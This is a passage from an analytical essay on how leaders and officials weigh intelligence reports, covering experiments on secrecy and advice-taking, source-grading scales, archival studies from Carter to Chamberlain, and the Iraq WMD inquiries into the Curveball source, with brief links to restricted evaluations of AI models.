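The readers in these experiments could read the whole document, but someone who receives a restricted evaluation may get only its conclusion, which leaves her less to judge it by. The label might then influence her more, or the missing detail might make her suspicious. Travers and his colleagues did not test either possibility.

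If people think better of a decision because it rested on secret information, as in their third experiment, a leader can gain credit by citing secret evidence that nobody else can examine. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three survey experiments on American attitudes to covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge. The experiments varied whether the government had kept its involvement secret while holding the circumstances and outcome constant. Secrecy lowered support when respondents did not know how an operation had ended. Once they knew, the outcome mattered far more than the secrecy. These experiments tested attitudes to secret policies, not belief in secret reports, but they suggest that voters will do little to punish a leader who relies on secrecy and succeeds.

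### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services try to give their readers something more informative than a label. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted, attaches a letter and a number to each piece of raw intelligence. The letter grades the source on its past record, so it roughly measures prior trust. The number grades the claim against everything else the service knows.

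| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The rules require officers to assign the two grades independently. An improbable story from a good source would be a B5, and a story from a bad source that others have confirmed would be an E1.

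Officers rarely grade this way. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an earlier study of an army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the graded reports had matching letter and number grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 74 per cent, so the grades did little to help a reader choose between reports.

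Matching grades can also mislead. If an officer marks a claim "probably true" mainly because it came from a "usually reliable" source, the number grading the claim repeats the letter grading the source. A reader who counts the two grades as separate support for the claim makes the same mistake as one who counts two agencies with the same informant as two sources.

Samet's own study examined how officers read the grades. His subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, who did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers for incoherent answers, so his results describe the more careful readers.

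In one task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had a report pointing to each. One report had the better source and the other had the more credible content. Over 100 such pairs, they chose the report with the more credible content 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Only one captain mostly followed the better source in both sessions.

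In another, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and estimated the missing grade. Ten of the 37 treated the grades as unrelated, as the army manual required. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most likely be graded 3.

These 27 captains also took an F ("cannot be judged") as a bad sign, though it means only that the service has no basis for an opinion. They thought a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to be "improbable" as "confirmed by other sources" (21 per cent against 9). A new evaluator with no record, as the AI institutes were in 2024, would get an F under this code, and readers like Samet's captains would hold that against it.

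Samet then asked the captains for probabilities. On average, they gave a "probably true" claim from an unreliable source a 56 per cent chance of being correct, and a "doubtfully true" claim from a completely reliable source 55 per cent, so two steps on the credibility scale mattered about as much as four on the reliability scale. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations but put very different numbers on the words. "Fairly reliable" meant 40 per cent to one captain and 80 per cent to another. If both needed 60 per cent to act, one would act on that grade and the other would wait. Most of the captains blamed such problems on officers who misread the scales, but the captains themselves had just reread the manual's definitions.

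It may be reasonable to care more about the claim than about its source. The number grading the claim is supposed to reflect all the other evidence, and a source's record matters only because it helps a reader judge whether the claim is true. Samet concluded that the services should replace the two grades with a single probability. That would remove the ambiguity, but a reader who saw only "70 per cent" could not tell whether the figure came from one trusted informant or from several independent sources. She would need to know this if a second agency later reported the same thing. Samet himself pointed out that "confirmed" may mean little when a few sources have all repeated the same improbable story.

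Later studies support only some of this. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu found in 2023 that the two grades had about equal influence when intelligence analysts judged whether information was accurate. Samet had asked how likely an attack was, which may explain the difference. The analysts in the 2023 study also answered the same questions twice, and their answers were more consistent when the grades matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. But matching grades also tend to produce extreme answers, and errors on the consistency measure tend to be smaller for extreme answers.

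Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, repeated the exercise with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-experts, using a measure without that flaw. People were most consistent when the two grades were moderately close, as in A3 or C1. They were less consistent when the grades clashed, as in the earlier study, but also when both grades were high or both were low, contrary to the earlier study. The new measure slightly penalises extreme answers, which may explain part of the drop when both grades were high or both were low. People were less consistent on clashing grades under either measure, yet a two-part code is most useful for these reports because a single grade would hide the conflict.

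Kelly and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to use each piece of information. People said they were more likely to use information they thought was accurate, but their ratings of its trustworthiness did not consistently predict their answers. This suggests that seeming trustworthy gives an evaluator influence only if it leads people to think the evaluator's findings are correct. The experimenters told the analysts that everything they were judging was top secret, so the study cannot show whether secrecy itself made a difference.

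### The weight people give to advice

A reader of graded intelligence may have no view of her own, but a senior official usually has one before the report arrives. Psychologists measure how far she moves from it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the official puts the danger at 10 per cent, an agency tells her it is 40 per cent, and she settles on 19 per cent. She has moved 9 points out of a possible 30, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

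In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied how people use advice by asking them for the dates of historical events. People wrote down an estimate, saw someone else's, and could then revise their own. They tended to move less than halfway toward the other estimate, which Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could show that people lost accuracy by staying close to their first guess. Other researchers have found the same pattern many times, often with an average weight of around 0.3 on the other person's estimate.

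Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the reasons behind an adviser's. If so, restricting an evaluation should make the problem worse, because the evaluator cannot supply the missing reasons even when the official asks.

How much accuracy a decision-maker loses by discounting advice depends on how good the adviser is. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and equally large, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, which halves her expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 still cuts it by 42 per cent, so she loses little. But if the adviser's typical error is only a third of hers, as it might be when a specialist has run tests that she has not, the best weight rises to 0.9 and cuts her expected squared error by 90 per cent. A weight of 0.3 then cuts it by only half, leaving five times as much expected squared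 error as the best weight would.

In their review *Advice Taking and Decision-Making*, Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) report that people give more weight to advice when the adviser is more expert or more confident. Expertise is a good reason to give advice more weight, but confidence is a good reason only if confident advisers are right more often. An adviser with something to gain can easily sound more certain than he is. Stated confidence is cheap talk, in the previous section's sense, when the adviser loses nothing by expressing it.

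An adviser's record also matters, but Yaniv and Kleinberger found that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. One mistake may outweigh several successes, which can be rational even if it seems unfair to evaluators. If an unreliable source raises the alarm whether or not there is danger, a single false alarm shows that it is unreliable. A correct warning doesn't change how much the source is trusted, because an unreliable source would have given the same warning.

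A low weight of advice is also not always an error. People guessing historical dates had no reason to think the other person wanted to mislead them, but an official dealing with an evaluator who has a stake in the decision may have good grounds for changing their view only a little, or not at all. The experiments show that people discount advice even without such grounds, so some of the resistance evaluators meet in government probably has nothing to do with their motives or methods.

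### Probability and confidence in the evidence

An estimate of 25 per cent may rest on hundreds of tests or on one anonymous tip, so confidence in it can vary. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observed that analysts and officials struggle to define "confidence" in an estimate. They proposed splitting it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of estimates that reasonable people could defend, and how far new information could move the estimate.

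The last of these can change what the official should do. Suppose the repairs cost 20 and would avert a loss of 100. At an estimated risk of 25 per cent, the expected loss is 25, so she should order the repairs if she has to decide now. Now suppose a week of further tests would move her estimate to either 5 or 45 per cent, with equal chances. At 5 per cent she would skip the repairs and face an expected loss of 5, and at 45 per cent she would order them for 20. Her average loss would be 12.5 instead of 20, so waiting is better if the delay adds less than 7.5 in expected harm. If the tests could only move her estimate to 23 or 27 per cent, she would order the repairs whatever the result, and would gain nothing by waiting.

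An agency that reports "25 per cent, low confidence" has not told her which of these situations she is in. The agency may mean that the evidence is poor but nobody can improve it by Friday, in which case she should act on the 25 per cent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. In their first experiment, each kind of confidence separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with no experience assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three kinds apart when they made political forecasts. These results are encouraging for evaluators willing to explain what they mean by "low confidence", but the experimenters had spelled out the distinctions for participants, and a busy agency may not do the same for its readers.

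Without such an explanation, officials may well take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". American intelligence guidance tells analysts to assign probability and confidence separately, but Irwin and Mandel found in 2023 that both analysts and non-experts treat the two as related. They are partly right. An analyst who puts an event at 99 per cent can hardly say she has little confidence in that figure, because there is only one point of room above it. An estimate of 25 per cent has no such constraint. If the analyst has already allowed for weak evidence in that estimate, an official who lowers it to 15 because of the words "low confidence" is discounting the report twice.

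In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numbers had predicted the opposite, and analysts have often preferred words partly for fear that precise figures would make leaders overconfident. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest estimators.

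Together, these results support giving leaders numbers but checking how the analysts arrived at them. Leaders can still receive conflicting numbers, as President Obama did before the Abbottabad raid. The finding about risky actions is also hard to apply to a warning. In a military operation the risky choice is to act, but for the head of the cyber agency doing nothing is risky too. An official who responds to a number by asking for more information may be taking a greater risk than one who acts.

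### From volunteers to leaders

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how government officials respond to restricted evidence about AI risk. A direct test would give officials the same evaluation of a model, show the methods to only half of them, and record which precautions each group would order. Until someone runs one, any conclusion about how officials respond to such evidence has to be drawn from experiments on other topics.

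The finding most likely to hold for leaders is that people interpret the same words and grades differently. The captains in Samet's study had studied the scale and still disagreed by 40 percentage points about what "fairly reliable" meant. Ministers have had less training in the scale, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more.

The secrecy heuristic is less certain to carry over. A volunteer may seldom have seen a formerly secret memo, but a president reads secret papers every morning, so the label doesn't make any one of them stand out. The label may still lead him to prefer secret papers to a newspaper or an academic study, as Mercado complained. It probably has more influence on people who see secret material only occasionally, such as the congressional staff who received classified briefings on AI models in April 2026.

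Hypothetical stakes limit all of these experiments. Participants lose nothing by praising a memo about a decades-old arms sale or ticking a box to say they would use a report. A minister who acts on a report spends money and may have to defend the decision in public. That could make her more careful with evidence or make her cling to a position she has already announced. The experiments don't show which, so they are better evidence of what people believe than of how they would act.

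People overrate secret reports and underrate advice in these experiments. Both findings can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. Travers and colleagues compared secret information with public information, usually on subjects where participants had no settled opinion. The advice experiments compared an adviser's estimate with the person's own. A secret report could therefore influence a leader who is new to a subject much more than one who made up her mind years ago.

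Both errors can occur in the same decision. Suppose the official who starts at 10 per cent and hears 40 from an agency should give the agency's estimate as much weight as her own. She ought to end at 25 per cent and order the repairs. If she gives public advice a weight of 0.3, she ends at 19 and waits. If a "secret" stamp raises the weight to 0.4, she ends at 22 and acts. The stamp may be no evidence of the report's quality, but it offsets part of her attachment to her first guess, so removing the secrecy heuristic alone would make her decision worse.

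## Archival studies of leaders and their intelligence analysts

Leaders have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and many leave papers behind. Researchers use declassified files to reconstruct what intelligence agencies told a leader, what he already believed, and what he then did. If his view changed, they look for the information he received shortly before and the reasons he gave. A private memo is usually better evidence of those reasons than a speech, since leaders write speeches to persuade.

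### What leaders and agencies look at

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied how leaders and intelligence agencies judge a hostile state's long-term intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases are American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter from 1977 to 1980, American views of the Soviet Union in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939.

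Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at changes in its military strength. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at actions that require sacrifice or carry risk, such as invading a country or signing a binding arms treaty, and ignore mere talk, such as promises of peace. Under her own selective attention thesis, leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things. Leaders credit signals that fit their expectations and their theories about the adversary. They also give great weight to vivid information, above all their impressions of people they have met. Agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's weapons.

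Each thesis predicts when people's views will change and what reasons they will give. If American leaders judged the Soviet Union by its arsenal, for example, their opinions should have shifted when the arsenal did, and they should have cited the arsenal as the reason in their memos.

Carter and his senior advisers rarely judged Soviet intentions by military capabilities, even though the Soviet Union was building up its forces throughout his term. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski had distrusted Moscow more than his colleagues did from the start, and he saw its intervention in Ethiopia that year as part of a larger plan. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was only exploiting an opportunity. When Soviet troops invaded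 Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter came to share Brzezinski's view, while Vance considered the invasion an aberration. Carter was angry partly because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when they met in Vienna that June.

Yarhi-Milo read the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American agencies, and found that the analysts, unlike the leaders, inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet strength. The agencies disagreed about how aggressive the Soviet Union was, and those that thought it stronger also thought it more aggressive.

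The gap grew under Reagan. Four summit meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev convinced him that the new Soviet leader was sincere. In 1988 the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan began and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, which persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet aims had changed. The agencies still described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and did not revise their view until mid-1989. Shultz said later that he had little confidence in their reports on the Soviet Union.

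British prime minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and decided that Hitler would keep his word. That winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack on the West. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, thought the reports were impossible to ignore because they all agreed. This is a good argument if the reports came from separate sources. Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, which were based on Hitler's promises. He stopped trusting those promises only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

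Yarhi-Milo concludes that selective attention fits all three cases best. She finds moderate support for the behaviour thesis, because Carter, Reagan and Chamberlain all responded to costly actions. The capabilities thesis describes the agencies well but not the leaders.

This gives a reason, mostly unrelated to trust, why leaders made little use of the estimates. In both American cases, the leaders decided what Moscow intended without using the joint estimates. More accurate counts of Soviet missiles would not have changed that, because Brzezinski and Vance were arguing about how to interpret Soviet conduct.

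Leaders may also know things that their analysts do not. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled having to bear in mind at briefings that Carter had met Brezhnev and might understand him better than Turner, who had not. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev has held up better than the agencies' estimates, but Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not judge whose assessments were correct, and her cases are too few to show how often a leader's impression is more accurate than an agency's estimate.

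Yarhi-Milo's evidence that some leaders failed to learn is weaker. Brzezinski and Vance started from different beliefs, so their disagreement does not by itself show bias. Yarhi-Milo points out that a rational person should still adjust his beliefs a little when evidence contradicts them, and says that Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not adjust his at all. But if Weinberger began 99 per cent sure that the Soviet Union was aggressive, and Gorbachev's concessions were five times as likely from a peaceful state as from an aggressive one, he should still have been 95 per cent sure afterwards, and he would have sounded much the same. His private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so she relied on his memoirs and interviews, which are unlikely to record so small a change.

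### Why honest leaders and analysts clash

The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010) summarises an argument by Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, that leaders and analysts will clash even when neither is acting in bad faith. A president has to win public support for his policy and live with having chosen it. Both are easier if he believes the policy beats the alternatives in every respect, though Jervis sees no reason to expect that to be true. The president may also have to hide his doubts from the people who carry out the policy, because their doubt could ruin it before it starts.

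If an analyst honestly gives a military operation a 60 per cent chance of success, the estimate helps the president decide, and he may be right to order the operation at those odds. But he will not want to repeat the figure to the soldiers or to Congress, because it makes his decision harder to defend.

Good news can be unwelcome when it undermines a leader's policy. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but his policy in Vietnam rested on the belief that they would.

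Leaders and legislators can also expect too much of intelligence agencies. After the 1974 coup in Portugal surprised Washington, members of Congress complained of an intelligence failure. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked why the United States should have foreseen the coup when the government it overthrew had not. If officials think less of an agency because it missed something nobody could have foreseen, they will trust it too little next time.

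### Neglect and politicisation

Clashes like these can turn into lasting breakdowns. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) sorts these breakdowns into three kinds. Neglect means that a leader ignores intelligence or picks out the parts that suit him. Excessive harmony means that neither side challenges the other, so both keep the same blind spots. Politicisation can be direct, when leaders use rewards or threats to change a particular conclusion, or indirect, when they let analysts know which answers would please them.

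In a later essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Rovner notes that some intelligence agencies contribute to their own irrelevance by avoiding policymakers to protect their objectivity.

Psychologists can explain neglect fairly easily, since people resist information that contradicts their strong beliefs. Politicisation is more puzzling, because a leader who dislikes an estimate can ignore it, whereas trying to change it risks a scandal.

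Rovner's explanation is that leaders need intelligence to persuade other people. An agency's endorsement carries special weight because the public assumes it rests on secrets nobody else has. This fits the experiment in which readers thought better of a decision when they believed the memo behind it had been secret. Rovner therefore expects leaders to press agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy and face serious domestic opposition to it. He considers both conditions necessary.

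Johnson's record on Vietnam includes both neglect and politicisation of intelligence. In 1964, when the CIA contradicted the belief behind his policy, he ignored its view without trying to change it. By 1967 he had nearly half a million troops in Vietnam, his administration was telling the public that the war was going well, and opposition was growing in Congress and on the streets. That year the intelligence agencies had to agree on the enemy's order of battle, meaning the size and make-up of its forces.

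In 1967 the American military command in Saigon estimated enemy strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had worked through captured documents, thought the true figure might be twice as high, largely because the command had undercounted guerrillas and part-time village militia. In August the deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington to object, wanting to leave the militia out of the count. He wrote that the command had been projecting an image of success, and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total whatever explanation came with it.

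In September the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent a senior aide, George Carver, to Saigon to settle the dispute, and Carver agreed to drop the militia from the total. The agencies' November estimate put enemy military forces at 223,000 to 248,000 and gave no figure for the militia. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and the claims of progress became much harder to believe.

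The command had a respectable argument. Many of the militia were poorly armed and rarely fought away from their villages, so adding them to regular soldiers could also mislead readers. Jervis warns that outsiders can seldom tell whether a leader is checking an estimate or demanding a different answer, and he suspects that they usually judge by which side of the policy debate they are on. Here the cable points to politicisation, because how reporters would react has no bearing on how many militia there were.

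Much of the documented pressure came from the military command, which had its own reputation to protect. The timing fits Rovner's account of Johnson's political needs, but it also fits the simpler explanation that generals were defending their own figures.

Rovner paired Johnson's two decisions in this way, and did the same with the Nixon and Ford administrations' treatment of the Soviet threat and with American and British intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He found that domestic politics was a better explanation than personal relationships or agency design for when leaders applied pressure.

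Some pressure seems to come from how an agency is organised. George Allen, an intelligence official during the Vietnam War, recalled that in the early 1960s military analysts had orders to write "Headway Reports", which contained only signs of progress. The analysts' careers depended on the organisation whose performance they were judging. Rovner's model concerns elected leaders who need public support, so it does not explain this kind of pressure.

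In his essay for FPRI, Rovner argues that politicisation makes estimates sound more certain than the evidence allows, discourages analysts from revisiting them, and can leave leaders and analysts suspicious of each other for years. It also deprives the leader of information, because he should not be reassured by an endorsement he would have received whatever the evidence. Members of Congress who do not know that analysts were pressured may still take the endorsement at face value.

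### Pearl Harbor, Midway and receptive commanders

Most studies of intelligence failures leave out successes, as Jervis, Dahl and colleagues note in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 15* (2018). This is a serious flaw, because something that precedes every failure may precede successes just as often. Jervis admits that he urged others to study successes but did not do so himself. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared the two in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He argues that general warnings are common but seldom enough to prevent an attack. In his view, leaders need a specific warning and must be receptive, meaning willing to listen to intelligence and act on it.

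His main comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the battle of Midway six months later. American officers had long known that Japan might attack the base at Pearl Harbor from the air. On 27 November 1941 Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning, but the message listed possible targets in South-East Asia and did not mention Hawaii. On 2 December, five days before the attack, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, learned that his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, had lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near the base, without Layton knowing.

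Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor began the modern study of surprise attacks. She thought that a mass of irrelevant information had hidden the true signs of the attack. Dahl puts more weight on missing information, since none of the warnings told Kimmel where and when Japan would strike.

In the spring of 1942, navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of Japan's naval messages. They concluded that Japan was preparing a large attack on a place it called AF. Rochefort thought AF was Midway, a small American-held atoll, but analysts in Washington doubted it. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to send an uncoded radio message saying that its water plant had broken down. They soon picked up a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

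By then Admiral Chester Nimitz had replaced Kimmel. He kept Layton, who briefed him daily, and he had seen the codebreakers correctly predict a Japanese move into the Coral Sea in early May. He also sent one of his officers to review Rochefort's evidence. When Layton told him where north-west of Midway the Japanese carriers would appear on the morning of 4 June, Nimitz committed all three of his available carriers to an ambush. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

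Nimitz's trust rested partly on the water message, which tested the most disputed part of the claim before he had to act on it, and on his own officer's inspection of the evidence. Many readers of a restricted evaluation lack such checks. A decision-maker who has only a good relationship with her analyst is in a weaker position than Nimitz was.

Trust in a good source can also do harm. Israel had a high-level informant in the Egyptian government before the war of October 1973. Rovner notes that the informant contributed to a belief that Egypt would attack only together with Syria, and only after acquiring long-range bombers. The belief was accurate until at least that summer, but it may have made Israeli leaders slow to respond when Egypt began to look more aggressive in the autumn.

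Pearl Harbor and Midway alone cannot show that a specific warning and a receptive commander are both necessary, because Nimitz had both a much better warning than Kimmel and more trust in his analysts. The United States was also at war by 1942, so Nimitz already expected Japan to attack somewhere and had to deploy his ships somewhere anyway. He could therefore act on less proof than a commander in peacetime. Stalin rejected repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941, which is some evidence that good warnings are not enough without a receptive leader.

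### How close analysts should be to leaders

Nimitz saw Layton every day, but many intelligence professionals have thought such closeness dangerous. Sherman Kent, a historian who later led the CIA's estimates office, argued in 1949 that analysts should keep some distance from policy so that leaders' wishes would not bias their judgement. But he also warned of a "sickness of irresponsibility" among analysts who took no part in policy. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, replied the same year that analysts could not give timely and relevant help unless they were involved in making policy.

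The former policymakers in the CIA guide tend to agree with Kendall and ask for close contact and regular feedback. Robert Gates, who became director of central intelligence in 1991, also thought that complete insulation would leave analysts isolated. In a 1992 speech he advised them on how to stay objective while working near people who want particular answers.

Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, has tried to make the dispute testable. His proximity hypothesis is that agencies close to policymakers produce useful analysis that policy preferences may distort, while distant agencies produce objective analysis that does little to improve decisions. He measures distance by an agency's formal independence, its physical separation from policymakers, and how often senior people on the two sides meet. Rovner objects that proximity may explain why an analyst absorbs a minister's views, but not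 why a minister would set out to change an estimate.

The cases suggest that distance from policymakers gives intelligence agencies little protection against politicisation. The CIA has its headquarters outside Washington and prides itself on its neutrality, but it still yielded to pressure over the order of battle. British agencies work closer to policymakers than American ones do, yet by Rovner's account leaders in both countries pressed their agencies over Iraq.

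Analysts' distance from the presidents was a disadvantage in Yarhi-Milo's American cases. Analysts who were not at the summits could not judge what Carter and Reagan had seen there, and their estimates did not address the evidence that the two presidents found convincing. With better contact, the analysts might have known what to address.

Leaders can also misjudge badly when they are close to their analysts. In 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's command in the Far East failed to foresee the North Korean invasion of the South and then China's entry into the war, even though his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, had worked for him for years. In their roundtable, Jervis and colleagues discuss how MacArthur's authoritarian manner affected his staff, so that he and they reinforced one another's misplaced confidence. Layton was also close to his commander, Nimitz, but Nimitz had the evidence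 checked. Daily contact probably helps most when the leader wants to find out whether he is wrong.

In *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), Marrin now calls for a much tighter relationship between analysts and policymakers, so that policymakers know what analysts know. Richard Betts hopes that analysis will matter more to policymakers than it has, but he is not confident that it will. He had argued in 1978 that an analyst who spots a danger must still convince leaders who trust their own ability to analyse events and, like other people, resist disturbing news. Closer contact gives the analyst more chances to persuade them, but it does not remove either obstacle.

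### What the files leave out

These studies rest on few cases. Yarhi-Milo studies three, all of Western democracies, because other states have not released enough material. Governments also decide which files to open, and they may wait longest to release papers that reveal sources or embarrass officials. The CIA guide notes that many policymakers prefer spoken briefings to written assessments, so some of what changed a leader's mind may never have reached the archive.

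Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott's *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), the book that Jervis and colleagues review, compares a failure with a later decision in the same war, which removes some of the differences between cases. It covers the Soviet Union in 1941, the United States in Korea, and Israel in 1973. Egypt's attack surprised Israel on 6 October 1973, but six days later a warning of a new Egyptian offensive reached the prime minister's inner cabinet during a meeting, and Israel had time to prepare. Bar-Joseph and McDermott credit leaders who learned from the first failure, and blame traits such as narcissism when leaders did not. Dahl finds the argument about learning unconvincing. He says the main evidence that Stalin had learned seems to be that Stalin listened the second time.

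It is especially hard to tell whether a leader distrusted a source or disliked its message. A leader who also rejected welcome reports from the same source probably distrusted it. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed warnings of the German invasion, including some from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo. That autumn he accepted intelligence, partly from Sorge, that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and he moved troops west to defend Moscow. He may have accepted it because he badly needed those troops, or because the invasion had proved Sorge right, which gave Stalin good reason to trust him more. Either reason would have led to the same decision, so a historian would need a record of what Stalin thought of Sorge before the autumn intelligence arrived.

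## Official inquiries into the Iraq weapons intelligence

After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, searchers failed to find the weapons programmes that American and British intelligence had described. Within two years, official inquiries obtained many of the intelligence files, which historians usually wait decades to see. The inquiries could also question the people who had written the files.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on tens of thousands of pages and interviews with more than 200 people. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, reported in March 2005. For its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, the commission also read the president's daily intelligence briefings, which the White House had refused to show the senators. In Britain,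 Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 after a five-month review. Sir John Chilcot's much longer inquiry into the whole war reported in 2016.

The inquiries' terms of reference limited what they could find. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the Silberman–Robb commission's statement that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee left until a second phase, finished only in 2008, the question of whether officials' public claims had matched the intelligence. The first two American reports therefore explain the agencies' errors much better than they explain how leaders used the agencies' work.

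### Curveball's route to the Security Council

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. In 2000 American agencies began to receive his claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, which inspectors would struggle to find. He had made up the story, and the CIA later suspected that he did so to get permanent asylum.

German intelligence officers could question Curveball and watch his behavior, but they could not inspect the sites he described. They would not let the Americans question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. They sent accounts of their interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon agency that handled human sources, which issued almost 100 reports based on his information between January 2000 and September 2001.

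Defense HUMINT could not interview him either. It could have looked into his past and motives, as the CIA routinely tried to do with sources it could not meet, but it did not try. Its officials told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job.

The CIA analysts who received the reports could check whether the story was consistent, technically feasible and compatible with satellite images. American contractors confirmed that the design would work, but this was weak evidence that the plants existed, because a competent engineer could describe a workable plant whether or not Iraq had built one. The satellite images were a better test, and they contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. The analysts discounted this by speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure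 to deceive satellites, a kind of reasoning that made the story almost impossible to disprove.

The CIA analysts also knew of problems with the man himself. An American official met him in May 2000 for a medical check on his claim to have witnessed a biological accident, and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English. In April 2002 a second foreign service thought much of his reporting was probably true, but said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Analysts at other agencies could not weigh such warnings because the CIA did not share its operational messages about him.

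The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons attributed its claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. Defense HUMINT had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again in July. Another took back his story after the war. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would take it as a judgement of the man himself. They also could not learn from the estimate that American intelligence had never had direct access to him, or that nearly everything on the mobile plants came from him.

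Around the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence asked a German intelligence representative for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that German intelligence would deny saying so. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

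On 19 December an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the matter. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The aide regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and his written summary played down the doubts. The subordinate says she then went to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her the decision was up to the analysts. Pavitt does not recall meeting her but told the commission he would have agreed that it was their decision.

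Defense HUMINT and the CIA's managers both left it to the analysts to check Curveball's reporting. The German service's official support for Curveball reassured the analysts, although its representative had privately warned against him.

Before presenting the American case to the United Nations Security Council, Secretary of State Colin Powell held several long meetings at CIA headquarters to strip weak claims from his speech. He could question senior officials for as long as he liked, but he could not ask about doubts that nobody had mentioned to him. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin about Curveball and, the night before the speech, told the CIA's director, George Tenet, that the German reporting had problems. McLaughlin does not remember the warning, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball.

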